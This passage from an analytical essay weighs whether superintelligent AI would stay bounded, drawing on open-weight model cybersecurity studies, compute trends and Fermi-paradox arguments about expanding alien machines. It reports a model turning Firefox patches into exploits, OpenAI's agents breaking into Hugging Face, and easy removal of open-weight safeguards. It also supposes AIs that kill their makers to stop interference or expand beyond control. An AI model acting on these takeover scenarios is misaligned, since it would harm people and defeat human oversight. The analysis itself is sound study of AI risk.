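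The evidence on attack and defence comes mostly from cybersecurity, and it is mixed. Drexler notes that some operating systems already come with mathematical proofs of their security, but most software doesn't. In an October 2026 study listed on Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*, researchers used GLM 5.3, a model anyone can download, to attack the Firefox browser. Firefox's developers had published corrections for security flaws but hadn't yet sent them to users. The model turned those corrections into working attacks on six releases, for about $1,000 each, and the attacks needed only one click from a user. Developers could reduce this problem by delivering updates sooner after publishing the corrections.

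On the other side, Hugging Face used an earlier version, GLM-5.2, to help defend itself when OpenAI's agents broke in. According to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn't*, the company's chief executive, Clem Delangue, argues that a system that stops one attack can stop millions more. Papadatos, a critic quoted in the article, calls this overstated because criminal gangs can change their tactics in a week and hospitals can't. Each may be right about a different kind of defender. Drexler was also most concerned with physical security, and we can learn little from a browser about whether a superintelligence could defeat an army.

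If an AI system destroyed a large part of civilisation and was then destroyed itself, people would lose almost as much as in a takeover, even though the system never had a decisive strategic advantage. Defences that only prevent a takeover are therefore too weak.

### Who can build a frontier system

The cost of training might keep dangerous systems few enough to monitor. Epoch AI combines many tests into an index of capability. By May 2026, at least four companies had a model within five points of the best score: OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and Meta. The Chinese companies Moonshot, Alibaba and Z.ai had models within ten points. A government could plausibly supervise a group this small.

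But several companies near the frontier publish their models' weights, the numbers needed to run a model, so others can run those models without the company's permission. Since January 2026, the best open-weight models had been four months behind the best closed ones on average. Epoch AI had put the gap at around three months in October 2025, so it wasn't steadily closing, but it was short.

The gap was somewhat longer in cybersecurity, at six to seven months by Epoch AI's October 2026 estimate. The UK's AISI found that GLM-5.2, released in June, was four to seven months behind, compared with six to ten months for earlier open-weight models. CAISI, its American counterpart, judged that GLM-5.2 was probably the best open-weight model for cyber work when it came out, but significantly weaker than the strongest closed American models. The Decoder's *Open-weight models now match frontier cyber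 performance from just four months ago* points out that users can easily bypass an open-weight model's safeguards, because nobody controls access to it.

Matching a model that once led can also take much less computation than building the first one did. Epoch AI estimates that xAI used about 5 × 10^26 calculations to train Grok 4, released in July 2025, though it calls this figure speculative. Six months later, Moonshot released Kimi K2.5, an open-weight model with a slightly higher score, trained with about 5.8 × 10^24. If both figures are right, Moonshot needed only about one eighty-sixth as much computation. High training costs therefore limit how many companies can lead much more than they limit how many people can run a model that would have led a few months earlier.

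How much a four-month lag matters depends on how fast takeoff is. If capability doubles every year, an open-weight system is only about 20 percent less capable than the leader. Someone who gave it an open-ended goal could do serious damage, but many equally capable systems would be available to stop it. If capability doubles every month, the leader is 16 times as capable. A hobbyist's system would then threaten the leading companies' defences much less, but few equally capable systems could restrain an open-ended system inside one of those companies.

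Supervision would have to cover both large and small AI projects. Bostrom expected governments to find large projects easily but to have trouble tracing small ones that had been secret from the start. Open-weight models make small projects more capable, because the people running them can skip the expensive training. In August 2025, Epoch AI found that models small enough to run on a consumer graphics card matched the performance of frontier models within a year. A government that wanted to find every capable open-ended system might eventually have to inspect home computers as well as data centres.

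## What the absence of visible alien machines can show

Nobody on Earth has built a superintelligence yet, but other civilisations may have had billions of years to build one. If even a few of their machines had open-ended goals, we might expect to see the results in the sky. Astronomers have found none, and some writers conclude that superintelligences rarely have such goals, or that they avoid contact with others.

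This is a version of the Fermi paradox. In 1950 the physicist Enrico Fermi asked his colleagues at Los Alamos where all the aliens were, given that there are so many stars and a civilisation would have had plenty of time to spread among them.

### Why the machines should be visible

A machine with an open-ended goal can always use more matter and energy, which is the idea behind instrumental convergence. Nearly all matter and energy lie beyond its home planet, but a probe needs relatively little energy to reach them if it can take a long time. Ivliev (2026), in *Autonomous AI-Cosmoindustry and the Quiet Expansion Filter*, calculates that a 10-kilogram probe moving at 1 percent of the speed of light carries about 12.5 gigawatt-hours of energy, which a large power station generates in half a day. At that speed it could cross the galaxy in ten million years. Sandberg, Drexler and Ord (2018),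 in *Dissolving the Fermi Paradox*, report that most estimates of the time needed to settle the galaxy are also around ten million years, roughly a thousandth of the galaxy's age.

A machine that ran on most of a galaxy's starlight would give off that energy as heat, which infrared telescopes can detect. Astronomers who surveyed 100,000 galaxies found none in which a civilisation was using more than 85 percent of the starlight. They could have missed a machine that used a few percent.

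We would have noticed alien machines if civilisations had arisen early enough and near enough to us, at least one of them had built a machine with an open-ended goal, and that machine had spread visibly. We have noticed none, so at least one of these claims is false. People who expect bounded AI would say that no such civilisation built a machine with an open-ended goal, but they need a reason to reject that claim and not the others.

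### Minds with no wish to expand

The astrophysicists Martin Rees and Mario Livio offer such a reason in Scientific American's *Most Aliens May Be Artificial Intelligence, Not Life as We Know It*. They think any aliens we detect will probably be electronic, because a biological civilisation may last only a few thousand years before machines replace it. Natural selection made living things competitive, but they argue that it won't shape the machines, which could spend a billion years leading "quiet, contemplative lives".

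Craig Walton, an earth scientist, disputes this in *Rare AI and the Fermi Paradox*. Selection needs only copies that vary and differ in how well they spread, so it can act on software too. Even a machine that tried to keep all its copies identical would struggle to do so across a galaxy, because messages take thousands of years to arrive and each copy has to adapt to local materials. One of Walton's readers replied that evolution produces habits that worked in the past, which don't include travelling to other stars. That may be true of the first machines, but if a few did spread, their descendants would soon outnumber the machines that stayed home.

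Even without natural selection, a machine can have another reason to expand. If its goal is to do as much mathematics as possible, it can use more computers, however peaceful it is.

*Cooperative Evolutionary Pressure and Diminishing Returns Might Explain the Fermi Paradox* (Vallstrom, 2024) suggests that extra resources may bring such small benefits that nobody has an incentive to colonise whole galaxies. This comes closer to the case for bounded AI, but diminishing returns don't make a goal bounded. Suppose a machine gains as much from going from 10 stars to 100 as it did from going from one to 10. Each new star adds less than the last but still adds something, so the machine stops only when the resources needed to reach another star outweigh the gain. If probes need few resources, that could take a long time.

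Expansion may also fail for practical reasons. *The Sustainability Solution to the Fermi Paradox* (Haqq-Misra and Baum, 2009) proposes that civilisations can't sustain exponential growth. Such a limit would rule out the fastest expansion, but a civilisation that launched one probe a year could still reach a great many stars.

### Backups among the stars

Ivliev, an independent researcher, thinks a sensible machine would expand in this modest way. Once a civilisation has AI that can run and repair industry in space, it can cheaply send archives and small factories to other stars, in case something destroys its home. In his notation, this is worth doing when

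pV > c

where V is the value the civilisation places on its survival, p is the probability of a catastrophe that only distant backups would survive, and c is their cost. Suppose the probability is 1 in 1,000 and the backups cost a millionth of everything the civilisation values. If the backups work, they are worth a thousand times what they cost.

Ivliev expects the probes to be small, to lie dormant most of the time and to make few copies of themselves, since uncontrolled copying would be dangerous. At one launch a year, probes would reach all of the roughly 10,000 stars within 100 light-years in 10,000 years. This looks like a bounded task, but a machine whose goal was to be as certain as possible of surviving would resemble Bostrom's paperclip counter, because it could always justify one more backup.

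Ivliev concludes that no old civilisation within reach of the Solar System ever got this far, because its probes should be here by now. Despite his paper's title, he doesn't claim that quiet machines surround us. His argument is less convincing than the one from starlight, because people have barely begun to search the Moon and asteroids for alien objects, and a small, inactive probe would be very hard to find.

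### Waiting for a colder universe

Sandberg, Armstrong and Ćirković (2017), in *That is not dead which can eternal lie*, suggest that the machines may be asleep. They call this the aestivation hypothesis, after the way some animals sleep through a hot summer. It relies on a physical limit on computing. Erasing one bit of information, which a computer must do to correct errors, takes at least

E = kT ln 2

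of energy, where T is the temperature of the place that receives the waste heat and k is a constant. The radiation that fills space is now at about 3 degrees above absolute zero. In about 1.4 trillion years it will have cooled as far as it can, and the same energy would then pay for up to 10^30 times as many erasures. A civilisation that wanted to compute as much as possible would therefore take control of a large region, switch nearly everything off, and wait.

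This explanation does not support the bounded forecast. The sleepers have an open-ended goal and are quiet only because they expect to achieve more later.

In *Comment on 'The aestivation hypothesis for resolving Fermi's paradox'*, Bennett, Hanson and Riedel (2019) point out a flaw in the hypothesis's physics. Erasing a bit moves disorder out of a computer's memory and into something else. They say the hypothesis assumes that this disorder has to go into the background radiation, but today's universe is full of other things that can absorb it. For example, if a machine has a hot rock and a cold one, an engine that runs on the heat flowing between them can power erasures until both rocks reach the same temperature. The number of erasures depends on how different their temperatures were to begin with, so the machine gains nothing by waiting for space to cool.

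Waiting would help only after a civilisation had taken control of all the matter it could reach and used up every such difference. The cooling also gives it another reason to expand, because it could use cold, inert matter to build containers that trap some of the background radiation, and put disorder in them. Bennett and colleagues acknowledge that their model leaves out much of the physics of an expanding universe. If they are right, though, a machine with open-ended goals has no reason to be dormant now.

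### One exception would be enough

Each of these explanations has to hold for almost every civilisation, since the chance of at least one exception grows with the number of civilisations. If the galaxy had produced 1,000 civilisations and 990 of them had kept their machines at home, any one of the other ten could have filled the galaxy long ago. Sandberg, Drexler and Ord make the same point about the idea that civilisations destroy themselves.

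Sandberg, Armstrong and Ćirković calculate that the energy in an Earth-sized planet could eventually power more computation than the whole observable universe could today. They suggest that a civilisation with bounded goals might therefore be content to wait at home. Such civilisations could be common, but their existence wouldn't stop a less patient one from expanding visibly.

Under the sleeping-civilisation hypothesis, the sleepers would leave machines on guard to stop anyone else from using up their resources, for example by banning probes that copy themselves. One old civilisation could then keep a very large region quiet. This would explain the silence, but a superintelligence that polices many galaxies is not self-contained.

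Walton raises a related problem for people who think AI usually destroys its makers. He argues that an AI aggressive enough to do that is unlikely to stay where it was built. A machine could kill its makers to stop them interfering with a bounded task, finish the task and go no further. Walton also considers the possibility that the machines destroy themselves too. But either explanation for the absence of visible alien machines would have to hold every time. He thinks it more likely that we are the first civilisation in the galaxy to come this far.

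### Perhaps nobody is there

A year before Drexler published his account of AI services, he, Sandberg and Ord argued in *Dissolving the Fermi Paradox* that an empty galaxy shouldn't surprise us. People usually estimate the number of civilisations by multiplying several factors, such as the rate at which stars form, the fraction of suitable planets on which life begins, and how long a civilisation remains detectable. Some of these factors are almost unknown, and using a single best guess for each hides how uncertain the product is.

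"Dissolving the Fermi Paradox" gives a simplified example in which the chance that intelligent life arises around a given star is the product of nine factors, each between 0 and 0.2. If we set every factor to the middle value, 0.1, the chance is one in a billion. A galaxy of 100 billion stars should then have about 100 civilisations, and the probability that it has none is about 4 × 10^-44. If we instead draw each factor at random from its range, the galaxy is empty 21 percent of the time, because a few low draws are enough to make the product tiny.

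"Dissolving the Fermi Paradox" uses ranges based on current science to estimate how likely we are to be alone. Before accounting for the lack of any detected aliens, it puts the probability at 52 percent for the galaxy and 38 percent for the observable universe. Accounting for it raises the first figure to between 53 and 99.6 percent and the second to between 39 and 85 percent, depending on which observations are included. The failure to find radio signals makes little difference. The highest figures result from including the observation that no aliens have settled our part of the galaxy.

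Those highest figures assume that a civilisation would normally spread, so someone who thinks superintelligent machines stay at home can't use them. The figures calculated before taking the silence into account don't have this problem, though they depend heavily on how uncertain the origin of life is. Sandberg, Drexler and Ord allowed the rate at which life begins to vary enormously. Even when they set every other factor to the most optimistic value in the literature, they found a 41 percent chance that we are alone in the galaxy.

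### Too far away to see yet

Expanding civilisations may also exist far away. *If Loud Aliens Explain Human Earliness, Quiet Aliens Are Also Rare* (Hanson, Martin and colleagues, 2021) starts from the observation that humans seem to have appeared early. If advanced life requires n very unlikely steps, the chance that a planet completes them within a time T is proportional to T^n. With six steps, a planet that stays habitable ten times as long has a million times the chance. Many stars will last far longer than the Sun, so most advanced life should appear long after us.

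Hanson and colleagues explain this by supposing that "grabby" civilisations will soon fill the universe, leaving no room for later ones to arise. They estimate that such civilisations already control 40 to 50 percent of its volume, and that our descendants could meet one in about 200 million to 2 billion years.

We may not see alien machines because they travel almost as fast as the light that would reveal them. Ignoring the expansion of the universe, suppose an expanding ("grabby") civilisation sets out from a billion light-years away at 80 percent of the speed of light. Light from its departure reaches us after a billion years, and its first ships arrive 250 million years later, so anyone here could see it coming only during those 250 million years. At 10 percent of the speed of light, the warning would last 9 billion years. Since we see nothing, Hanson and colleagues infer that grabby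 civilisations expand at more than half the speed of light.

The model depends on an uncertain number of unlikely steps. The puzzle it solves would mostly disappear only if that number were low and planets around small, long-lived stars were almost never habitable. The model also assumes that an occupied region looks clearly different, but a region occupied by Ivliev's small probes might not. If the model is right, the universe contains many expanding civilisations and our sky would still look empty. By its middle estimate, we should expect our galaxy to have had at least one other civilisation only if more than 10,000 quiet civilisations arise for every grabby one.

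### How much silence changes the odds

One hypothesis is that every superintelligence is self-contained. Another is that every civilisation that gets far enough builds at least one open-ended machine that expands. Let a be the probability, before we look at the sky, that no such civilisation arose near enough to matter, and m the probability that we would miss its machines if one did arise.

If the first hypothesis is true, we will certainly see nothing. If the second is true, the probability of seeing nothing is a + (1 − a)m. For someone who began by thinking the two equally likely, Bayes' rule gives the new probability of the first:

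P(self-contained | silence) = 1 / (1 + a + (1 − a)m)

| Chance that nobody arose near enough (a) | We would certainly see the machines (m = 0) | We would have a 50 percent chance of missing them (m = 0.5) |
|---|---|---|
| **1 percent** | 99 percent | 66 percent |
| **52 percent** | 66 percent | 57 percent |
| **90 percent** | 53 percent | 51 percent |

The absence of visible alien machines is strong evidence only if we are almost sure both that civilisations arose nearby and that we would see their machines. Sandberg, Drexler and Ord put the chance that no other civilisation exists nearby at 52 percent, which makes the absence modest evidence at best. Their figure counts only civilisations that exist now, and machines might outlast their makers, so the right value may be somewhat lower. At 38 percent, the top result for a visible machine would be 72 percent instead of 66. If nearby civilisations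 are probably absent, as in the bottom row, seeing no machines barely changes the odds.

The example also favours the bounded forecast by testing its most extreme form, that nobody anywhere will ever build an open-ended superintelligence. Most people who hold the forecast expect such machines to be rare. If a galaxy had produced a million civilisations and only one in 10,000 had built an expanding machine, there would still be 100 of them, so seeing none would count against the moderate forecast too. We also could not tell from here whether a machine had taken over its home planet and stopped, so an empty sky is poor evidence that superintelligences stay within the limits their makers set.
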